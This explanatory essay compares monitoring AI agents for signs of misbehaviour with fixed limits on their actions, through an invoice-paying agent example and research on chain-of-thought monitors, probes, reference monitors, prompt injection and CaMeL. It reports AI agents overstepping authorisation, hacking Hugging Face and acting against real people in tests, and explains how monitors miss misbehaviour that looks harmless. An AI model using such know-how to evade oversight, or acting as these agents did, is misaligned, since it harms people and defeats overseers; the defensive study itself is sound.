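# Detecting misbehaviour and restricting actions: two kinds of AI oversight compared

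## Two ways to oversee an AI system

AI oversight means tracking what an AI system does and holding it to the limits people have set. The need is greatest with AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long task largely by itself. An agent can write and run code, browse the web, send messages or move money. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, as *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models. Developers, and the organisations that use their agents, therefore add safeguards.

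Some safeguards detect that something is wrong, while others restrict what any action can do, whether or not anything is wrong. Researchers often use "oversight" only for detection. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report of May 2026 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. In a summary of the report, Taylor equates oversight with the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. A fixed limit on payments detects nothing, so it would not count under that definition. But it serves the same purpose, so a company choosing how to protect itself has to weigh both kinds of safeguard.

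### The invoice agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and instructs the bank to pay. The company worries that the agent might pay a fraudulent invoice by mistake, because an outsider has tricked it, or because it has developed an aim that nobody gave it.

The company can have a second AI model read the agent's reasoning as the agent writes it, and raise an alarm at any passage that suggests fraud, such as a remark that the supplier does not exist. That remark is a *tell*, which is any sign in a model's reasoning, internal activity, test results or actions from which an overseer infers that the model is misbehaving. The second model is a *monitor*, a term that also covers a person or an ordinary program doing the same job.

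The company can instead arrange with its bank that no payment to a new payee goes out until a second person has approved it with a cryptographic key that the agent does not hold. This is a *procedural invariant*, a rule enforced on every action, or at every step of a process, whatever the action looks like and whatever the model intends. The rule delays an honest payment to a new plumber just as it delays a payment to a shell company.

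### A test for telling them apart

Detecting misbehaviour and restricting actions can look alike from outside, since both may end with a stopped payment. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the safeguard would still work if the harmful act and its reasoning looked exactly like harmless ones.

The fraud monitor would miss a fraudulent invoice if the agent's reasoning about it reads like its reasoning about a real one. The second key would still work, because the bank requires it for every new payee, whether or not anyone suspects fraud.

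The rule delays payments to new payees, but the bank does not treat newness as evidence of fraud in the case at hand. Most new payees are genuine, and the rule delays them all. A safeguard can also be automatic without being an invariant. A blocklist of known fraudsters is fixed and automatic, and the bank may check every payment against it, but it fails the test because a fraudster who is not on the list looks like anyone else. A list of approved accounts, with payment to all others forbidden, passes the test.

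Passing the test guarantees little. The second-key rule prevents the agent from sending money to a new payee by itself, but it does not block an inflated invoice from an existing supplier, which the monitor might catch. The guarantee also holds only if the rule is in force. If the agent can edit the bank's list of existing payees, it can get round the rule without any key.

Another common invariant is the *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. If an invoice agent's sandbox gives it no access to the payroll files, the agent cannot leak them, even if its request for them would have looked innocent.

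### Where an overseer can look for tells

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the findings of *Loss of Oversight*, lists four "oversight surfaces", or parts of an AI system that an overseer can examine: internal activations, chain of thought, external actions, and communication between agents.

The *chain of thought* (CoT) is the text a model writes while working on a task, before or between its actions. The invoice agent might write several paragraphs on whether an invoice matches its order. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring this text for intent to misbehave. It concedes that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as with every other known oversight method.

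*Activations* are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. People cannot read them directly, so researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether some property, such as deception, is present. For example, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a training reward by cheating at the task) and probes that detect it in real time. A probe on the invoice agent might flag misbehaviour even when the agent's written reasoning showed no sign of it.

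External actions are what the agent does in the world, which here means issuing payment instructions, opening files and sending emails. Communication between agents matters once the company has several of them. If one agent orders goods and another pays for them, their messages could reveal an arrangement that would not be visible from the orders or the payments alone.

The list is one way to divide the subject. The abstract of *Loss of Oversight* itself lists five sources of signal instead: model behaviour, chain-of-thought reasoning, activations and circuits, memory architectures, and honesty training. It includes memory architectures because today's agents store their notes as text that people can read, and future agents might not. It includes honesty training because a model might report its own misconduct.

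Test results can also provide signs of misbehaviour, but they can mislead. Before deploying the agent, the company might want to know whether the underlying model can forge a convincing invoice. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it is *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. Testers respond with *elicitation*, which means prompting or training the model to show its full ability. Tests of conduct have a similar weakness, since a model may recognise that it is or might be in a test (*evaluation awareness*) and behave better than it would in actual use.

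How well monitoring works depends on the system as well as the overseer. *Monitorability* is the degree to which monitors can catch a system when it does something undesirable. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, which covers mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening.

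### Mixed cases

Real safeguards often combine the two kinds, and the test helps to find which part is doing what.

An *action-only monitor*, which sees what a model does but not its chain of thought, still relies on signs of misbehaviour, though it can seem closer to a fixed rule because it ignores what the model writes about its reasons. A monitor that reviews the invoice agent's payments looks for odd amounts, strange timing or an unlikely supplier, and it will miss a fraudulent payment with none of these. According to Taylor's summary, *Loss of Oversight* treats action-only monitoring as a baseline of oversight for tasks where harmful actions are "obviously incriminating". *Monitoring Monitorability*, which proposes a set of evaluations for monitorability, finds that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform action-only monitors in practical settings, as one would expect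 if both depend on signs and the reasoning contains more of them.

If the monitor can also freeze the payments it flags, it creates a real barrier, since frozen money can't leave the bank. But it only freezes a payment when it detects a sign of misbehaviour, so the combination fails the test at the same point as the monitor alone. Much of what AI researchers call *control* has this form. UK AISI describes control protocols as adding to action-only monitoring by blocking, rolling back or resampling suspicious outputs (resampling means having the model produce the output again), and reports that the experts it interviewed disagree on whether action monitoring and control will be enough to prevent harm. If the bank instead freezes every payment until the monitor clears it, a monitor crash no longer lets money out, but the monitor still clears fraudulent payments that look harmless.

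Compulsory human review is harder to classify because it combines both approaches. Suppose a manager must approve every payment above £10,000. This requirement is an invariant, and it holds however convincing a forged invoice is. But the manager's decision depends on spotting tells in the invoice. The rule therefore guarantees that someone reviews the invoice, but not that they notice anything wrong with it.

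The second key in the running example has the same weakness. If the key-holder approves after a glance at the invoice, the rule adds only a delay and one more chance to notice a problem. The rule is more useful if the key-holder calls the supplier on a number from the original contract, because the agent had no part in producing that evidence.

People may be unable to review the work of AI agents properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents that produce large volumes of intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, argues that meaningful oversight takes more than putting humans in the loop. Reviewers need enough access to a system to understand it, and the information that AI systems supply can mislead them and worsen automation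 bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. A company can enforce the rule that a manager must sign every large payment for years, even as the manager comes to approve payments with hardly any review.

### Rare harms and false alarms

A detector's *recall* is the share of bad cases it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. Even when both are good, its alarms can be nearly useless if bad cases are rare.

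If agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 95 of the harmful actions. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, less than 1%, are therefore real. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 840 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to check them all, and would still miss the five harmful actions that the monitor didn't flag.

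| Recall | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Cutting the false-positive rate improves these results, while even perfect recall barely changes them. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare an event is when judging what an alarm means. UBC lecture slides (2012) on the paper give a harsher setting than the one above, with a million audit records a day, one or two intrusions, about ten records for each intrusion, and a single security officer. With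 two intrusions, the monitor from the first row of the table would flag 19 records from the intrusions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* points out that a detector can easily avoid missing attacks by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. It adds that when false alarms are frequent, people in practice disable the system or stop paying attention to it.

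A second monitor can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates and checks only what the first one flagged, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real, but the two monitors together miss ten harmful actions instead of five. This arithmetic assumes that the monitors make their mistakes independently. Two AI models that read the same reasoning may well make the same mistakes, and Taylor includes studying which monitoring approaches are likely to fail together among the research most worth doing.

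Invariants avoid the base-rate problem only because they don't involve picking out the harmful cases, and they can still require many approvals. If 2% of a million payments go to new payees, the second-key rule requires 20,000 approvals, about twice the number of alarms in the first row of the table.

### The same pair in computer security

Computer security has long had both kinds of safeguard, under the names of intrusion detection and access control. In the 1980s, Denning based *An Intrusion-Detection Model* on the hypothesis that security violations can be detected from abnormal patterns in a system's audit records. Access control fixes in advance who may do what. Its classic device is the reference monitor, a small, tamper-proof component that every access to a resource must pass through.

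NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, on a meeting held in October 1987, summarises a three-part policy that David Clark and David Wilson had proposed that year for protecting business records. The first part is separation of duties, which means, for instance, that the clerk who prepares a payment voucher cannot also issue the cheque for it. The second is well-formed transactions, which means that staff can change the books only through set procedures that keep the records consistent. These two parts are invariants, and the third is an audit trail, which an investigator can check for signs that something went wrong anyway.

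UK AISI adopted the same combination in 2026. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond the task. It paused its riskiest tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what changed before most testing resumed: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of tests, and a reassessment of how the institute designs tests and their environments.

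## The case for watching what a model reveals

Real-time monitoring, which UK AISI added to its tests in August 2026, has strong support among researchers there and among OpenAI's leaders. Six researchers then at UK AISI signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as individuals, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment training has worked. He argues that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, so they have to find out by observation.

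### Harms that no rule mentions

A rule covers only what its writer thought to include. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying small suppliers three weeks late to make the company's month-end cash balance look better. The suppliers are genuine, the amounts are correct, and no rule covers payment dates. A monitor told to flag anything the company would object to could still catch a remark in the agent's reasoning about delaying payments for this purpose.

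A strict list of permitted actions blocks many harms that nobody imagined, because it forbids everything else. The argument for watching what a model reveals therefore concerns the harm an agent can do with permitted actions, and an agent needs many of those to do useful work.

OpenAI used a model internally for long, open-ended tasks, including mathematical research. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the model's persistence gave it more chances to overstep what users had authorised. Monitoring during a limited internal rollout revealed behaviour that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI halted access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before allowing restricted use again. The rebuilding suggests that the monitoring had gaps too.

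OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes fixed tests, which measure known risks, from monitoring during training and use, which helps the company understand how models behave. Ordinary conversations can also reveal signs of problems. OpenAI has described a way to find what it calls "unknown unknowns" by having a reasoning model study users' reactions for signs that something went wrong, including cases where the users haven't noticed a problem.

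### Intent, and why a model would write it down

A fraudulent payment looks the same whether the invoice agent made a mistake, was tricked or had an aim of its own, but the company would respond to each cause differently. It might address a mistake with better supplier data and prevent further tricks with better screening of incoming documents. If the agent meant to defraud the company, the company would want to take the model out of service.

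An agent's written reasoning can often show whether it is misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives examples of models that wrote "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The reasoning can also reveal a bad aim before the model acts on it, or show testers that the model knew it was being tested.

A model that plans to misbehave may still write the plan down, partly because of how developers train reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Training rewards the final answer and, if developers are careful, neither rewards nor penalises the reasoning. Pachocki argues that the model then has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning, whereas training does push its answers to look helpful and harmless. OpenAI has tried to leave the reasoning out of training rewards in this way since its first reasoning model,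 o1-preview. It hid that model's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid later pressure to make the text presentable, and partly to stop rivals from training on it.

The other part of the explanation is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards. To do further work on a result from the top, the model has to write something down and read it back in at the bottom, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls this the externalised reasoning property: for hard enough tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes there.

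The paper distinguishes this necessity from propensity, a habit of thinking out loud when the task doesn't require it. Paying one fake invoice takes little thought, so a monitor that catches it is relying on the model's habit. A fraud that runs for months, with matching purchase orders and consistent cover stories, probably takes a lot of reasoning. Necessity is a more reliable basis for oversight because the model can't simply stop thinking out loud and still complete the task.

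Even when a model has to reason in text to complete a task, only some of its reasoning is guaranteed to appear there. The incriminating part could be missing while the rest looks innocent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust agents with high-stakes work. The paper treats the opportunity to monitor reasoning as partly luck, because models happen to reason in human language and future designs might not.

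### Working out what happened

When a rule blocks an action, the log shows what the agent tried to do. The agent's chain of thought can help investigators work out why it tried to do that, and how one step led to the next.

The largest public example came after a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated independently. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), its team had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The team also had about 1.2 million file fragments from an unsanctioned message board.

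No small team could read all that, so METR used AI models to do much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Records of reasoning made the reconstruction possible, and Hall and Thompson judged the report remarkably thorough, but the investigators could not be sure that their AI assistants had described the other agents' conduct truthfully.

OpenAI has begun to publish such findings itself. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, explains how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such behaviour. It came with six reports on cases from the previous six months.

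### What the agent's freedom costs

A monitor interrupts only the work it flags. In the earlier arithmetic, it caused about half as many interruptions as the second-key rule, which is a modest advantage. A larger advantage is that a monitored agent can attempt more tasks, including jobs that need the web, all of which a sandbox without internet access rules out.

Much of the burden falls on the developer instead. A developer that wants honest reasoning has to refrain from training the reasoning itself, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* concedes that some training of that sort might substantially improve alignment. The developer may also have to use more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often nearly match a larger one's ability and be much easier to monitor. The study calls the extra computation, compared with the larger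 model, a "monitorability tax".

### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

The monitor is usually a language model with a prompt that describes what to look for. For the invoice agent, that might be any sign that the agent questions whether a supplier exists, follows instructions hidden in a document, or plans to conceal a payment.

Software then passes the monitor a record of the agent's work. *Monitoring Monitorability* compares three versions of this record. A CoT-only monitor gets the reasoning but no tool calls, tool results or final answer. An action-only monitor gets the tool calls, tool results and final answer but no reasoning. An all-messages monitor gets everything, and OpenAI generally runs its monitors this way.

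The monitor uses the record to judge whether the agent is doing what the prompt describes. If it gives a score instead of a yes or no, someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Researchers commonly run the monitor on ordinary traffic, pick an acceptable false-positive rate, and report the recall at that rate.

The monitor can be a weaker model than the agent, which matters if a developer doesn't trust its strongest model to watch copies of itself. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that weak monitors did better with more time to think, and that the extra time helped more if they could read the agent's chain of thought.

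After an alarm, the software can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. Even a monitor with many false alarms is usable if the agent can easily retry the step, but it may not be if every alarm goes to a person.

Timing also limits what a monitor can achieve. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system OpenAI disclosed in March, in which a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' reasoning and tool use after each session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. A monitor on that schedule would detect a fraudulent payment after the money had gone. To stop the payment, it would have to finish its review before the bank acted, and the agent would have to wait.

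### What OpenAI measured in 2025

CoT monitors had an early success in catching reward hacking during training. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, examined more broadly how much a monitor can tell about a model's behaviour. A monitor's answers are hard to check because nobody can look inside a model and confirm why it acted, so the researchers built three kinds of evaluation in which the model's behaviour reveals the right answer.

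In *intervention evaluations*, researchers change one thing and look for its effect. They might add a hint to a multiple-choice question, see whether the model's answers shift towards it, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model. In more realistic versions, they add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, or say that the user wrote the story the model has to judge.

*Process evaluations* use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to a solution, which experts listed in advance. If the model reaches the correct answer, it almost certainly took one of these routes, so the monitor should find that route in the reasoning.

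*Outcome-property evaluations* use tasks where the result shows how the model behaved. If a model's program passes every test on an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to spot evidence of the cheating.

The study scores monitors by multiplying recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

score = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

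A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The researchers call the score g-mean² because it is the square of a geometric mean. They chose it because it doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so they can compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it can't show what share of alarms will be real. The monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would score 0.94, yet fewer than 1% of its alarms were real when harmful actions were rare.

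Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because a model may pick the hinted answer by chance. In the study's worked example, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers therefore gets a perfect recall score. But if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, a monitor can miss a quarter of the cases where the hint mattered and still get a perfect score. The researchers therefore recommend tasks where the model would rarely show the behaviour without the intervention.

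Monitors that saw only an agent's actions gave middling results. Those that saw only its chain of thought did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort, and those that saw all messages generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and scores were generally low when monitors had only actions or short reasoning. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's agents.

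The clearest misses came from tasks that the model could not complete because it lacked a tool or an image. The model only had to claim that it had done the work, and it probably didn't need written reasoning to tell that lie. Given the distinction between necessity and propensity, we would expect misses in such cases.

The researchers also checked whether their evaluations could detect a decline. When they rewarded a model for hard-to-read reasoning in general, its overall score fell sharply. When they penalised only certain topics, the score fell in just one of 13 evaluations, so a narrower set of tests could easily have missed the decline. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) later reused six of the evaluations on 12 models. It found that how closely monitorability correlated with a model's ability to control its own reasoning text depended on the evaluation, which is another reason not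 to rely on a single kind of evaluation.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning they wrote in reply. This made the models substantially easier to monitor in many of the test environments. The company could do the same with the invoice agent by asking why it chose a particular account. The method works only if the agent is as open when questioned as it was before.

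### OpenAI's monitoring in 2026

By October 2026 OpenAI had a more elaborate system for its internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. People handle the response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has red teams try to defeat it.

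Layers like these can save money and reduce false alarms, since a probe costs little to run and an investigating agent can look harder at fewer cases. But false alarms remain a serious problem for AI reviewers. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI reviewers caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, but only about 40% of their alarms were real. That share would be lower wherever misbehaviour is rarer than in the study.

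OpenAI also uses monitors to compare models. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI says it is deploying misalignment monitoring broadly. It also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags doesn't show whether Astra behaved better or revealed less. OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limit on its alignment results.

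### One imperfect layer

OpenAI's system card for Astra presents the model's underlying alignment as the main protection and chain-of-thought monitoring as an "additional layer of protection", the news site Transformer reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside alignment, sandboxing and safeguards that block actions.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call monitors "the main oversight of internally deployed agents" and note that developers often build them from their own internal models. If alignment training fails in an unexpected way, a developer may depend on those monitors to find out.

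A monitor that raises no alarm provides only weak reassurance. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that a misaligned model's text can look entirely harmless when a task requires no written reasoning, and cautions developers against a false sense of safety. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is already "progressively diminishing", and expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing constraint on AI progress.

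## The case for limiting what any action can do

A monitor becomes less useful as models reveal less, but a limit on actions works even when no one recognises bad intent. If the bank refuses to pay a new account without a second key, the invoice agent gains nothing by hiding its reasons. Security engineers have relied on such limits for decades, because a competent intruder tries to look like an ordinary user.

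*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, applies this approach to AI agents. It argues that developers should treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce security rules outside it. Good behaviour by the model helps, but the system's security must not depend on it. The same requirements apply whether a forbidden action results from an outsider's trick, an error or the model's own misaligned aims. AI control, the research programme that plans for models that may be working against their overseers, also does not rely on a model's good intentions.

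### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gave an early and influential account of how to build such a limit. A panel wrote it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine and clear everyone inside to the highest level. That defence fails if a legitimate user is hostile and can write and run programs. An AI agent that runs code on a company's systems is in a similar position.

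The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks a list of permissions every time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource and the permitted actions in the cells. The invoice agent's row might let it read invoices and purchase orders and submit payments to approved suppliers, but give it no access to payroll. Despite its name, a reference monitor only checks whether the table permits an action, not whether the program shows signs of misbehaviour.

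Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- **It must always run.** Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. If the agent pays through a checked gateway, but an old script on the same server can also reach the bank, the company has to secure the script too.
- **It must be tamper-proof.** The agent must not be able to edit the table or the gateway's code.
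- **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The third requirement ruled out the commercial systems of the time. One Honeywell operating system, with its supporting software, contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. It also failed the first requirement, because it suspended its memory checks while doing certain jobs for users.

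Anderson wanted a mechanism that people could verify because break-in tests could find flaws but could not show that a system was secure. (Every known team of testers had broken in by 1972.) Testing an AI monitor with simulated misbehaviour has the same limitation, and a monitor built on a large language model is far too big to verify in the way Anderson had in mind. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using language models as reference monitors partly because nobody has a precise specification of what such a model will allow, so nobody can prove that it follows one.

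The reference monitor needs other safeguards alongside it. Anderson's list includes identifying users reliably, protecting equipment and securing communications. For example, even a perfect payment gateway can't stop a thief who has the second key.

### Four principles for the invoice agent

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) collects eight principles for designing such mechanisms. The principles are meant as warnings, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. Four of them apply directly to the invoice agent.

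*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses everything it has not explicitly permitted. The argument for this is that mistakes are more likely to be noticed. If the company forgets to add a genuine supplier to its approved list, the payment fails, the supplier complains and someone corrects the list. If the company instead uses a blocklist and forgets to add a fraudster, the payment goes through and perhaps nobody notices.

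*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, maintenance and recovery from a crash. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If the company removes a supplier at noon and the gateway is still using the list it loaded at nine, the agent can keep paying that supplier all afternoon.

*Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the permissions that the job requires. The invoice agent does not need to read payroll files or change supplier records, so it should not be able to. This limits the damage from both errors and attacks, and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a permission. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a failure of least privilege in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many of the commands that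 could send data to unknown sites, but one common network command was exempt by mistake. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak secret keys.

*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys to open a lock instead of one. The company can give the keys to different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes. The second-key rule for new payees also follows it, provided that the agent cannot obtain the second key and the key-holder hasn't begun approving everything out of fatigue.

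A fifth principle, *open design*, is that a protection should hold even if attackers know how it works, as long as they don't have the keys. The company could fully describe the second-key rule to the agent without weakening it, but describing exactly what the fraud monitor looks for might help a dishonest agent avoid detection.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered the suggestion that a reliable record of break-ins could replace more elaborate mechanisms for preventing them. They wrote that computer systems rarely used this approach, because a clever attacker who has broken in can undo the damage and alter the record. But they cautioned against thinking too narrowly about barriers, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, since these can create false confidence in the whole system.

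### Why the NCSC would not rely on filters

Anyone who sends the company an invoice is also sending text for the agent to read. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in such text, hoping the model will follow them. A forged invoice might contain hidden instructions to pay a different account.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues for limiting such attacks by design. It compares them with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command, so the database never treats the input as an instruction.

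A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the invoice as a single run of text and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can train the model to prioritise their instructions, mark which parts are data, or try to detect attacks. These measures help, but the model still does not separate instructions from data internally. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges for them.

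The company should therefore expect some attacks to get through and use fixed safeguards outside the model to limit what they can achieve. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the remaining risk is still too high, the company may have to do the job without a language model.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, make a similar argument about systems that, like the invoice agent, combine untrusted inputs, access to private data and the power to act on the outside world. Training may make attacks succeed less often, they argue, but it cannot guarantee that none will, so security depends on whether someone finds an attack that works. Even if each forged invoice has only a 1% chance of fooling the agent, an attacker who sends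 300 has about a 95% chance of fooling it at least once, assuming the chances are independent.

David C recommends monitoring as well. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed requests to use a tool can reveal the attack early. Restrictions can therefore also help with detection. For example, a run of refused payments is worth investigating even though no money has moved.

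### How CaMeL handles an invoice

Taken literally, the rule about dropping privileges would stop the invoice agent from doing its job, because a supplier has no right to make payments from the company's account. CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to let an agent use the information it reads without following any instructions in it. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that proves its holder may use something.

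*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main parts as two language models and an ordinary program, called the interpreter, that carries out the actions. Suppose a manager asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from Hartley Plumbing if it matches the purchase order.

**The planner.** The first model receives the manager's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the emails or documents. It writes the whole plan in advance, in a restricted form of the programming language Python. A simplified plan might be:

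```
email   = latest_email(sender="Hartley Plumbing")
invoice = ask_reader("Find the amount and account number", email)
order   = purchase_order("Hartley Plumbing")
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    send_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=order.amount)
```

Hidden text in the invoice cannot add a step to this plan, because the planner never sees the invoice.

**The quarantined reader.** The interpreter then runs the plan. It needs a language model to find the amount and account number in the email, so it passes the email to the second model. This reader has no tools and can only return the requested details in a set format. A planted instruction may well mislead it, but can at worst make it return false details.

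An attacker could still steal the money with just a false account number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. The account number's label shows that it came from an outside email, and any value the interpreter computes from it is also labelled with that source.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that examines the proposed action and the labels, then allows or refuses the action. One policy that Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce stops an agent from changing a password unless the new password comes from a trusted source. The company could write a similar policy requiring every account number to come from its own supplier records.

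Under that policy, the interpreter would refuse to run the last line of the plan even if the invoice were genuine. A revised plan could look up the account in the supplier records and pass the check. The invoice would then affect only whether the payment went out, not where the money went or how much was sent. The labels for permitted readers work similarly. A policy could use them to stop the agent from emailing payroll figures to a supplier not permitted to see them.

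A sandbox gives weaker protection than CaMeL against planted instructions, because it may not control what passes through the connections it allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email. A planted instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can block that message because of where the data came from.

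The policy check is an invariant, but CaMeL's defence against planted instructions assumes that the planner is honest. A planner with aims of its own could write a harmful plan, and only the policies would be left to stop it. A policy that checks accounts against the company's records would still work, but one that only rejects data from outsiders might not.

### What it blocks and what it costs

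Researchers often test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 harmless office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 35 goals that an attacker might pursue through planted instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and agents completed a comparable share of their tasks.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark for teams in which one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and each level of protection. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

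| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
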